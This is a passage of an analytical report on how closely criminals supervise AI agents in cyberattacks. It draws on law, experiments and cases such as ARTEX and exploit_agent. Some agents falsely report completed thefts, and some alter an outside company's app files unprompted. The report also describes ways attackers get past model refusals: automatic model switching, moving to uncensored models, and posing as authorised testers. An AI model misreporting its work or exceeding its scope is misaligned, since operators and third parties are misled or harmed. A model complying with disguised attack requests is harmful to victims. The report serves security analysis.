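A well-known gang that let an agent negotiate alone would count against the theory, as would a phisher who read every message. Some operators will also misjudge their own interests and neglect an agent they should be watching.

### The risk of prison

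Criminals can go to prison, which is a larger loss than most firms face from a careless agent and suggests that criminals should check more. Ford and Clancy (2021) wrote in *Breaking the Ransomware Cycle* that the cost and risk to ransomware attackers had "all but disappeared", but even a small risk of prison could matter in the checking rule. Suppose the criminal with only $50 at stake would pay $1 million to stay out of prison. Checking would then pay after all if more than about one step in 1.3 million gave them away.

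Prison raises L only for mistakes that expose the operator, and most mistakes don't. Deleting a victim's database doesn't help the police identify who sent the agent, but logging in from the operator's home connection might. The operator can prevent most of the dangerous mistakes before the run by keeping the agent away from anything that identifies them. Ten hours of careful set-up at $25 an hour costs $250, while reviewing 400,000 steps at $1 each costs $400,000. Criminals do get the set-up wrong, as the ShinyHunters affiliate did by exposing the address of a staging server, but fear of prison should still lead them to put most of their effort into it.

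Some mistakes expose the operator less directly. An agent that shuts down a hospital, for example, may bring far more police attention than the theft its operator intended. Even a careless thief therefore has a reason to list places the agent must not touch, but this list too can be written once, before leaving.

Criminal groups faced a version of this problem with human accomplices. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models organisations that work better when members know more about one another but are then more vulnerable to the police, so splitting into cells can be worthwhile. An operator who follows an agent's work closely may run a similar risk, because supervision can leave additional evidence, and the threat of prison is then partly a reason to supervise less.

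## Deniability as a reason to delegate

A criminal who follows an agent's work closely will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing about it. Premise 3 is that criminals avoid checking because they value deniability. Deniability means different things depending on the audience. An operator has legal deniability if a prosecutor can't prove what they intended or knew. Moral deniability is feeling less responsible for an act because someone or something else carried it out, and it can include escaping other people's blame. Political deniability lets a government disown those who act for it.

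An agent could provide any of these without giving its operator a reason to stop monitoring it. Someone who finds it easier to let an agent steal than to steal in person may still want to know how much it stole. The premise that criminals leave agents unsupervised therefore needs evidence about whether people check on an agent after delegating to it, but most of the research is about the decision to delegate.

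### Orders and reports as evidence

Covert groups had to choose between control and secrecy long before AI. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that terrorist groups keep records such as expense reports, although they need to stay hidden, because leaders can't fully trust their operatives. Some attack targets that alienate the group's supporters, and others waste or steal its money. To prevent this, leaders have to give orders, demand reports and punish people who disobey. But the police can seize any order or report, and each contact may lead them from one member to the next. Leaders therefore tend to give up some control when the police are close, and to accept more risk of exposure when an undisciplined attack would seriously damage the group.

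By this reasoning, a criminal under heavy police pressure should supervise an AI agent less. But the trade-off changes when the operative is a program. An agent doesn't pocket the money or inform on its operator in return for a lighter sentence, though it can still overreach and make mistakes, so the operator still has a reason to control it. More importantly, a terrorist leader can avoid creating a report by not asking for one, whereas an agent's instructions and reports exist in writing whether or not the operator reads them.

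Reading the agent's reports leaves a few more traces. The operator has to connect to the server, and the log records any question they type to the agent. For someone working alone, this probably adds little to the risk from what the log already contains. The added risk is larger in a gang, where members pass reports to each other and the police may arrest them separately and persuade them to testify.

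An operator could also have the framework delete its records as soon as the agent no longer needs them, which would leave little to check. If the framework routinely deleted logs that the operator had never read, that would be fairly good evidence that a criminal was giving up control for security.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under the long-standing doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses someone blameless to commit a crime, such as a child or a deceived employee, is as guilty as if they had acted directly. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder, even though she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. An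 operator whose AI agent robs the intended victim by an unexpected method is in a similar position.

The doctrine concerns blameless people, and an AI model is not legally a person. A court could treat an agent as a tool, as it would a bomb with a timer. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) removed the doubt in that state. A person there may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) reported the change shortly before it took effect. Under the Utah Code's *Use of artificial intelligence*, a sentencing judge may also count an AI system's material assistance as an aggravating factor if the defendant used the system knowingly or intentionally.

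An agent gives its operator almost no legal deniability for a crime they asked it to commit. The goal they typed is evidence of intent, even if they refuse to read the results.

Deniability could matter more for harm that the operator didn't request. Suppose an agent sent to steal from a medical supplier also shuts down a hospital. Whether the operator is guilty of that too may depend on what they knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, whose leading American statement is in Global-Tech v. SEB, a defendant can't always escape guilt by having avoided the knowledge.

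The U.S. Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) involved Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that had copied a French company's fryer, using one sold in Hong Kong without American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed the French company's patent and cleared the product. According to the law firm Finnegan, the Court concluded that Pentalpha's only possible motive for not telling him was to preserve plausible deniability if somebody later accused it of infringement.

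This is a clear example of someone arranging not to know, and it failed. The Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The case was civil, but the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling could also set the standard for federal criminal cases in which the prosecution must prove knowledge.

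An operator who merely goes away may not meet the test. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard, partly because it didn't require active efforts to avoid knowing. An operator who tells an agent not to report which systems it damages has made such an effort, but one who starts it on Friday and returns on Monday may only have been reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial and unjustified risk and took it anyway. Ignorance is therefore a weaker defense for a criminal who has done more to avoid knowing.

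Some computer crimes require only recklessness, and others require even less. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, somebody who intentionally breaks into a computer can be guilty of damaging it even if they were not reckless about the damage. Their state of mind mainly affects the sentence. For a first offence that causes serious harm, the maximum is generally ten years if the damage was intentional, five if it was reckless and one if it was neither. An operator who reads that the agent is wrecking a hospital's systems and lets it continue risks a higher maximum sentence. This gives operators a legal reason not to monitor the agent, but failing to monitor it does not protect them from charges for the theft itself.

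A defendant might instead argue that the AI acted by itself. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* rules this out for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The section comes from the bill AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes it as applying in civil actions, so it doesn't stop someone facing prosecution from making this argument. It helps a victim sue a criminal only if the victim can identify the criminal.

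The defence was weak even before California banned it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, mentions one failed use of it and no successful ones. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay $812.02. The Utah Code (2026) also bars the defence in consumer-protection cases.

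| Rule | Civil or criminal | Effect on an operator's deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | Criminal | Using a blameless intermediary is no excuse |
| Wilful blindness | Criminal in origin, extended to civil patent cases in 2011 | Deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it |
| Utah, offences committed through AI | Criminal | Intentionally prompting the offence is enough for guilt |
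| Utah, AI as an aggravating factor | Criminal (sentencing) | Knowing use may lead to a harsher sentence |
| Utah, consumer protection | Mainly civil and administrative | No defence that the AI did it |
| California, AB 316 | Civil | No defence that the AI acted autonomously |

### Feeling less responsible

Delegating can give people an excuse that they believe even if the law rejects it. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an intermediary to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when intermediaries made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could get a selfish result without asking for it by choosing an intermediary who shared little. They tended to choose the ones who gave away the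 least, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

Other people may also accept the excuse. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four and gave one member of each group 20 points to divide. This decider could give everyone five points, or choose an unfair split of nine each for the decider and a partner and one each for the other two. The decider could also let the partner choose. One of the two who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from other players.

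Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves were penalized an average of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the partner chose the same split, their average penalty fell to 1.31 points, while the partner's was 3.96. Deciders responded to this incentive, with 56% delegating in the version with penalties and 17% in the version without them. When other students played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

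An AI agent can't be penalised as a human partner can, so a better guide may be another version of the game, in which the decider could leave the choice to a computerised die. Everyone knew the die would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating to it cut the decider's penalty by 36%, from 4.64 points to 2.98, while delegating to a person cut it by 69%. If people see an agent as more like a die than a partner, its operator will escape some but not most of the blame.

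The best-known evidence about AI comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so lying was profitable. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program and differed only in how they instructed it:

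| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation: reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. The researchers' explanation is that vague instructions let people get a dishonest result without spelling it out. A criminal who types "get me cryptocurrency" and leaves the method to the agent seems to be doing something similar.

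One reason to be cautious about the 15% is that only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone choosing at random would have been classed as honest one time in seven, or 14%. The result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls, but neither check rules out that some people may have chosen settings near the middle without firmly intending to cheat. The researchers also asked participants about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the idea that delegation encourages cheating by easing guilt remains an inference.

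Criminals usually instruct agents in ordinary language, and the effect was much smaller with such instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. They classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. The team then repeated the comparison with a task that let people under-report their earnings to avoid a tax. Participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. These repeats all come from the same team, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

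The difference was much larger in how often the instructions were carried out. Human intermediaries obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. So an AI agent may be more useful to a criminal because it complies than because it lets the criminal feel innocent, and a criminal can benefit from that compliance while still watching the agent closely.

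Paid laboratory tasks are also a poor guide to career criminals. The participants were mostly honest when they acted for themselves. They could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the ten rolls, and they did not risk prison. A career thief has already decided to steal, so using an agent may relieve little guilt.

Some people may be too selfish to need the excuse. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants could delegate a decision about sharing money, and those who kept it gave recipients less than the intermediaries did. If criminals are like those who kept the decision, moral deniability should matter least to experienced offenders. It may matter more to somebody who would never break into a network by hand but would type a sentence asking an agent for money.

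None of these experiments measured whether people checked what happened after they delegated. A 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang comes closer, although it involved no delegation. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which option was better for another person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't, which shows that some people avoid learning about the harm they may cause. These participants lost nothing by staying ignorant, but a thief who never checks an agent's results may miss a theft that failed.

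### Governments that disown their hackers

Political deniability gives a government a stronger reason to keep its distance, because doing so can help it avoid responsibility under international law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations involved. A government that directed every step of such operations would have had a much weaker case.

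An AI agent gives a government less deniability than rebels or a criminal gang would. Rebels and gangs have their own motives, so the government can credibly claim that they acted for themselves, but an agent needs somebody to give it a goal. If that person is an intelligence officer acting in an official capacity, the state is responsible, even if the officer exceeds their orders. An agent's one advantage over a human hacker is that foreign police can't arrest and question it, but its logs may reveal as much as a confession would.

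A government that wants deniability would do better to tolerate or pay a gang that runs its own agents, because it can then disown the gang. This gives the government a reason not to supervise the gang, but the gang may still supervise its agents closely, particularly if it gets paid only for results.

A government could also admit that an agent was its own but claim that the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Other countries might find this hard to disprove, and it could give them a reason not to retaliate. But the government would have to admit to the intrusion, which a spy agency would normally try to avoid. The excuse is therefore more useful after a disaster than as a reason to leave agents unsupervised in routine work.

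### Whether criminals want deniability

None of the criminals in the cases described so far gave deniability as a reason for leaving an agent alone, so premise 3 lacks direct evidence. This doesn't refute the premise, because people who wanted to be able to deny an act might not write that down. But the only remaining support for it comes from laboratory games and guesses about legal incentives.

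Anonymity may also make deniability unnecessary, since a criminal whom the police never identify doesn't need an explanation for a court. Anonymity protects against charges for both the theft and any unplanned damage, whereas not knowing what the agent did helps only with the damage. Deniability is therefore at most a backup for criminals who fear being identified.

An AI agent is a worse second line of defence than a human accomplice because its operator normally has to put orders in writing, whereas a gang leader can give them in person and leave no record. Köbis and colleagues themselves point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. This evidence can easily get out. Some installations of the ARTEX platform were left exposed on the internet, and researchers learned from them what some users had asked their agents.

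The ARTEX users who asked whether a target had been compromised also don't seem to have wanted to stay ignorant. Someone who only wanted to save time would ask that question, but someone trying to preserve deniability would avoid it, because asking puts their interest in the crime on record and invites an answer they can't later claim not to have known. The Russian-speaking criminal who put agents' findings through a second test also wanted to know more about the agents' work. But these cases involve crimes the operators intended, and the same people might still prefer not to hear about accidental damage.

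The overall argument can hold without premise 3, because the time it takes to supervise an agent already explains why many criminals would leave one alone. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about the most valuable crimes. Criminals who neglect their agents to save time should start watching once an agent gets into a valuable network. If they want deniability, they should be at least as careful not to look as they are with lesser crimes, because they would most want to deny the serious ones.

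## How closely criminals supervise their agents in observed attacks

Security companies have recovered some of the instructions that criminals gave their agents, and records of what the agents did next. This evidence tests the premises more directly than incentives or laboratory games do. The crimes range from state espionage to attempted cryptocurrency theft, and the amount of human direction varies widely.

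### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. The group had links to China and targeted 30 organisations, and AI automated up to 90% of the campaign, according to Check Point figures reported by Hiru News. teiss' *When AI Becomes the Attacker* describes an agent that explored networks, looked for weaknesses, moved between machines and kept track of the operation over several days. People set the objectives and oversaw the outcomes.

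Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at four to six decision points per intrusion, which would be 120 to 180 decisions if the intrusions against all 30 targets had been carried out in full. The agent took far more steps than that, but a spy only needs to approve the ones that might raise an alarm. The campaign therefore fits the prediction that spies supervise their agents closely, provided that the decisions came before the risky steps and somebody thought about them. Anthropic's later tests of its coding agent, in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command, are a reason to doubt that anybody thought about them.

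The 90% figure measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much freedom it had. A group can give an agent nearly all the work and still make every decision the group cares about.

### One attacker and nine government agencies

Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* describes an investigation in which the security company Gambit found that one person had broken into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker had commercial AI exploit security weaknesses, and reached tax records, civil registry data, patient files and electoral infrastructure. Researchers discovered this only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

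The attacker breached nine agencies over about seven weeks. That is more than five days per agency, enough time for one person to give the AI a lot of direction, so the number of agencies is weak evidence that the attacker supervised it little.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, covers the Mexican breach and Chinese espionage, and claims that AI has gone from assisting attackers to running the operation. A Check Point executive was more cautious, telling a reporter that the past year's attacks did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026). The executive's account is probably the better guide to supervision, since an AI can do all the hands-on work while a person decides what it should do next.

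### Six hours with prepared instructions

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attack in the second quarter of 2026 in which the attacker did much of the human work before the agents started. Google's investigators traced the attack to someone who was probably after money. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, and gave them written procedures for finding and collecting login details. The agents compromised thousands of credentials.

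CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours, and that the agents dealt with errors themselves. The attacker may still have been watching, because six hours is short enough to sit through and someone who had just built a new tool might well want to see whether it worked.

The playbooks also provided a kind of control, so an operation like this can be closely directed even when it runs unattended. A written procedure leaves the agent fewer choices than an instruction like "get me passwords". Playbooks also make efficient use of human effort, because one correction applies to every later theft.

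### Inside ten ARTEX databases

The fullest record of what criminals ask their agents to do comes from ARTEX, the hacking platform its developer released in July 2026. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Ten installations exposed their entire databases by mistake. The databases recorded the operators' instructions, which models they had chosen and the steps the agents took. Check Point published its full analysis in November as *Hacking on Autopilot*.

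ARTEX needs little from an operator after the start. *ARTEX* (Aubard, 2026) describes how the system works, based on a Microsoft analysis. The operator sets a scope and a goal, and one agent turns the goal into results that the system can verify. A planning agent divides the work among other agents, which record their findings in a shared database. The planner can choose a new step in response to each discovery. Another agent writes up the results and the evidence for them.

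The operator can follow all of this without intervening. According to Microsoft, operators can also set ARTEX to switch models automatically, so work need not wait for them if a model refuses a request.

One operator gave ARTEX 292 objectives and told it to send USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, to the operator's wallet. Gibson writes that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. The agents produced 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. It ran for four days, according to Antipov (2026).

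That works out at about 70 messages a minute, day and night. Nobody could have approved the agents' steps one by one at that speed. An operator could only have supervised this campaign by sampling the messages, checking the results or stopping the run.

Another operator used agents to steal signing certificates, which an iPhone uses to decide whether to trust an app. From 14 to 29 October, the agents attacked ten services that sell these certificates and stole more than 300, along with their passwords. A check found that only three could still sign apps. Antipov reports that the agents processed 36 billion tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, at a cost of roughly $700 to $1,500. That is about $230 to $500 in model fees for each usable certificate.

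The third campaign was aimed at the trade in hacked gaming accounts. In five days, agents attacked 13 sites and found more than 190,000 sets of login details for the game Honor of Kings. A spot check suggested that 3.3% of them, or about 6,000, still worked. Model fees were $180 to $360, or about three to six cents per working account.

According to Gibson, operators in the ten databases sometimes came back to ask about progress and results, and occasionally adjusted priorities. Changing priorities counts as correction because it redirects the agents. Premise 2 still holds for these installations as stated, since it claims only that operators checked little, not that they never checked.

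The timing of those checks may matter as much as their number. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. An operator who checks each morning and evening will usually learn of such a break-in after it has happened. They can still decide what to do with the access, but they can't prevent a mistake made during the break-in.

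### Which of these were autonomous failures

The false reports of theft are the clearest autonomous failure in the ARTEX study. Some agents in the cryptocurrency campaign announced that they had withdrawn money when a server had only returned a positive reply. Nobody had asked them to report false successes, and the reports misled the person they were working for. The platform had an agent whose job was to turn goals into verifiable results, so the automated checking was evidently not good enough.

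The operator could have caught these errors in seconds, because USDT transfers are recorded on a public ledger and anyone who knows a wallet's address can look up its balance. The false reports may still have lost the operator money, since an agent that wrongly concludes it has stolen the funds may stop trying. It is unclear how many of the 292 objectives the agents abandoned for this reason, or whether any of those would otherwise have made money.

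The agents took the certificates and gaming accounts their operators had sent them to take, but most turned out to be worthless. Old passwords stop working, and certificates expire or get revoked, however well an agent does its job, so a low yield alone doesn't show that the agents failed. If they had described all 300 certificates as usable, that would have been a false report of success.

The altered files are the hardest case to classify. While looking for a way into a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $600,000, agents came across access keys that let them change files belonging to a service that distributes iPhone apps. They overwrote some of those files, which made it possible to replace the apps customers would install. Antipov reports that the owners restored the original file and that no theft of funds was recorded. According to Gibson, the agents found and carried out this compromise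 on their own.

Attacking an outside service was overreach only if the operator had ruled out such a target. Accounts of the study disagree on what the number 292 refers to. Gibson calls them objectives, while Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, calls them targets. If the operator listed 292 targets and meant the agents to stay within the list, attacking an outside service would break a limit. If the list was only a starting point, the agents were showing initiative that the operator would probably have welcomed.

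The second reading seems more likely, because the operator wanted money, the altered files offered a possible route to it, and the agents had no known instruction to leave other companies alone. On that reading, this was misuse that included a harmful step the agents thought of themselves. If a lawful security tester's agent had done the same thing, it would have overreached, because the tester's contract would have named the systems the agent could touch.

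One of the four outcomes is definitely an autonomous failure, of the most mundane kind, and another may be one. The study contains no clear case of agents turning against their operator or pursuing their own goals.

### What ten careless operators can tell us

Check Point could read these ten databases because nobody had secured them. People who leave their own servers open may well be careless about their agents too, so criminals in general probably supervise their agents more closely than this sample suggests. Careful operators are also harder to find, since many ARTEX installations sit behind firewalls or on private networks.

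The ten are also only about 0.6% of the live installations that Check Point found. By December, researchers had counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, most of them new since the developer withdrew the original, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Even if the ten operators had been picked at random and none supervised their agents closely, up to about a quarter of all operators could still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level.

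Some attackers work at the keyboard. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, describes one who abandoned a model with guardrails for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Unlike an automatic switch in ARTEX, this change required a person to notice the problem and react.

A lack of prompts doesn't prove that nobody was watching. The person behind the cryptocurrency campaign could have checked the wallet every hour for four days without sending a prompt.

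But the larger argument depends on whether anyone corrected the agents, and the databases are better evidence of that than of whether anyone was watching. An agent whose operator reads along without intervening gets no more correction than one left alone. Even so, "no further prompts" may leave out some corrections, because an operator could have paused a task or shut down the server without writing a prompt.

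The FBI notes that the ARTEX framework requires minimal human interaction after someone sets the objective. Operators can still supervise it more closely than it requires, so the FBI's description adds little evidence about how closely they do.

Check Point also sells protection against attacks like these, so it benefits when they sound alarming. That is a reason to be careful with its broad claims about autonomous attacks operating at scale. Its accounts of the empty wallet, the imaginary thefts and the 300 certificates that yielded three usable ones are less suspect, because they make the attackers look less dangerous. Mousicos reports that experts still think ordinary good security practice is enough to keep companies safe.

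### An attack that Google calls fully automated

On 16 November 2026, eleven days after Check Point first published its findings, Google announced an even less supervised attack. Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent in what Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that the system found software vulnerabilities, developed exploits for them and attacked French websites without human involvement. Clues in Russian suggested that the operator spoke the language.

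"Fully automated" describes the attack itself. Someone still had to build exploit_agent and start it, just as someone had to type the goals into ARTEX. The cryptocurrency campaign also ran without further prompts, so the two may differ less than the word "first" implies. It would be useful to know whether a person or the system chose the French websites, because a system that picks its own victims has much more freedom than one that works through a list.

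It is also hard to prove from the victim's side that no human was supervising. Investigators may be able to tell that software issued the commands, for instance from their speed, but they can't tell from those traces whether the operator was watching and would have stepped in if something had gone wrong.

Otto reports that Google found such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. This is indirect evidence that the stakes were low for the operators, since one who badly needed to stay hidden would have had a reason to slow the agent down or review its riskier steps before they ran.

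Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also advertises a product, since it combines its warning about attackers with an explanation of how the company's own AI defends against them. Google's investigators may be completely right about exploit_agent, but one system can't support the title's claim about attackers in general.

The attack on the websites by exploit_agent was the least supervised of the five, but on this evidence it was misuse rather than autonomous failure, because somebody built the agent to break into things and it did. The ARTEX agents did fail, in a campaign with about the same amount of human direction.

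### Whether the cheapest crimes got the least attention

The cases broadly follow the prediction that operators with less to lose supervise less. The order of the middle rows is approximate, because a thief who prepared detailed playbooks is hard to compare with one who gave a vague goal and checked on the agent later.

| Operation | Human role while the agents worked | What a mistake could cost the operator |
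|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Four to six decisions per intrusion | Secret access to a chosen target |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | One attacker involved for about seven weeks, amount of direction uncertain | Access to government records |
| Six-hour credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Little needed, after detailed preparation | A foothold in one organisation's cloud |
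| ARTEX installations generally, autumn 2026 | Progress checks and occasional changes of priority | Mostly model fees and one of many targets |
| ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign, 2026 | No further prompts | Model fees and one of 292 objectives |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | None, according to Google | Probably little, given how noisy it was |

The ARTEX campaigns cost so little that human supervision would have been their main expense. At $25 an hour, watching the certificate campaign for eight hours a day over two weeks would have cost $2,800, about two to four times as much as the models. For the gaming accounts, five days of watching would have cost $1,000, compared with at most $360 for the models.

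The cryptocurrency campaign processed only 167.5 million tokens. At the rate paid in the certificate campaign, its model fees would have been between $3 and $7, while watching it for eight hours a day would have cost $800. The actual rate may have been different, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher for the fees to match the cost of supervision.

A quick look at the wallet was still worth the time, because it could have shown the operator within a day that the reported thefts were false. The operator could then have told the agents to confirm each theft against the public ledger. Either the operator didn't look, or looked and did nothing for the rest of the four days. Either would be hard to explain if criminals always checked as much as was worthwhile. But with only a few dollars invested, the operator may not have cared enough to get the campaign right.

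Crimes that require little from the operator can still do great harm to other people. According to the FBI, ARTEX users stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further client accounts.

Five operations are too few to separate the effect of low-stakes targets from the effect of better agents, because the table is also almost in order of date. The spies came first and kept the most control, and the least supervised attacks all came in the autumn of 2026. Agents improved a great deal over that year, so operators may have supervised less because their agents needed less help, regardless of the crime or the stakes. This would follow from the checking rule, since a lower error rate makes each check worth less.

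Vapor Panda, a spy group linked to China, makes a fairer comparison because it used the same tool at the same time. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations. Investigators confirmed further activity after the initial break-in at only nine of them.

The group may have let its agents search widely and then chosen a few victims for closer attention, as the theory would predict for valuable targets. But the agents may also have failed nearly everywhere else, or investigators may have missed some of what they did. In any case, one would not expect spies who put stealth first to attack 200 organisations with a noisy tool. Recovered instructions from Vapor Panda, like those in the ten databases, would test the theory much better than another example of low-value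 theft.

### Time, deniability and skill

If operators leave agents unsupervised to save time, and not for deniability, they should start watching when an agent reaches something valuable. The altered app files seem to offer a test of this. The agents, in pursuit of $600,000, could change what a company's customers installed, and as far as anyone knows they proceeded without instructions.

An operator who doesn't start watching when an agent reaches something valuable may not know that it has, which is a simpler explanation than a wish for deniability. Somebody who checks on an agent once a day will miss a valuable opening that appears and disappears between checks, even if they would have been eager to supervise it. A criminal who wanted to save time sensibly would have the agent send an alert when it got into something important. Finding that setting in an operator's configuration would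 be good evidence against deniability, while an instruction not to send alerts would be good evidence for it.

Lack of skill is another possible reason for leaving agents alone. The FBI warns that ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations against several targets at once. A person who can't understand the agents' commands will catch few mistakes by reading them, so r in the checking rule (the chance that a review catches a mistake) is close to zero. They would have little reason to read more closely, even with a valuable target and plenty of time. They could still ask whether the agents had got in, which is one of the few things the ARTEX operators asked.

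## What outsiders can see and stop

The model's provider, the server's host, the victim or the police may stop an agent even if the criminal running it ignores it. Premise 4, that criminals' agents receive less correction than anyone else's, depends on how often these outsiders succeed.

### Closing the account

The model's provider is in the best position to notice, because the agent's whole record passes through it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to study. Anthropic could tell which stage of an attack each account was working on. Of the 832, 560 had used AI for preparation such as writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

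The number of bans doesn't show how quickly they came, and speed matters more when an agent works fast. The hacktivist whom Anthropic found using stolen keys for a month had 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban a week later would be too late to stop that break-in, though it could prevent another.

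Stolen keys make the provider's job harder, especially when an attacker spreads requests over several keys, as the hacktivist's software did. Accounts are also easy to replace. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who register new accounts automatically and use intermediaries to hide their identities.

A ban may still work better against an absent operator than a present one. Someone at the keyboard can switch to another account in minutes, but an agent whose only key stops working on Saturday may sit idle until its operator returns on Monday. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and taps where the model directs. Google disabled the assets behind it, but its developers seem to have planned for losing a key, because they had built in a way to send the program a new Gemini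 key without reinstalling it.

A provider can also read everything and still misjudge it, because an honest security tester would send many of the same requests as an attacker. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises research by the security company CrowdStrike on attacks between May and August. All four groups got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing, and found ways to let their campaigns run by themselves for fairly long periods.

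Providers sometimes stop attacks that don't involve their own models. Google found that criminals were planning a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It didn't think they had used Gemini, although the style of their code suggested they had used some AI model. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. Anthropic also contacted victims and authorities about the ShinyHunters affiliates. This was worth doing because banning an intruder doesn't disable the passwords they have stolen.

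### Switching off the server

The agent framework has to run on a computer, which criminals often rent. If the hosting company switches that computer off, the agent stops, whichever model it was using. The hosting company can tell that a server is exchanging traffic with a model company and many other organisations, but encryption hides most of the content, so it usually sees much less than the model provider does.

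ARTEX is easier to spot than most. Every build of its web console shows the same small icon in the browser tab, and about three-quarters of the exposed consoles use the same network port, according to The Hacker News. A host could search its own machines for both, but it would then have to decide which customers to cut off, because many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports on a count of more than 1,400 exposed installations, at least a tenth of them used alongside other malicious tools. The true criminal share could be far higher.

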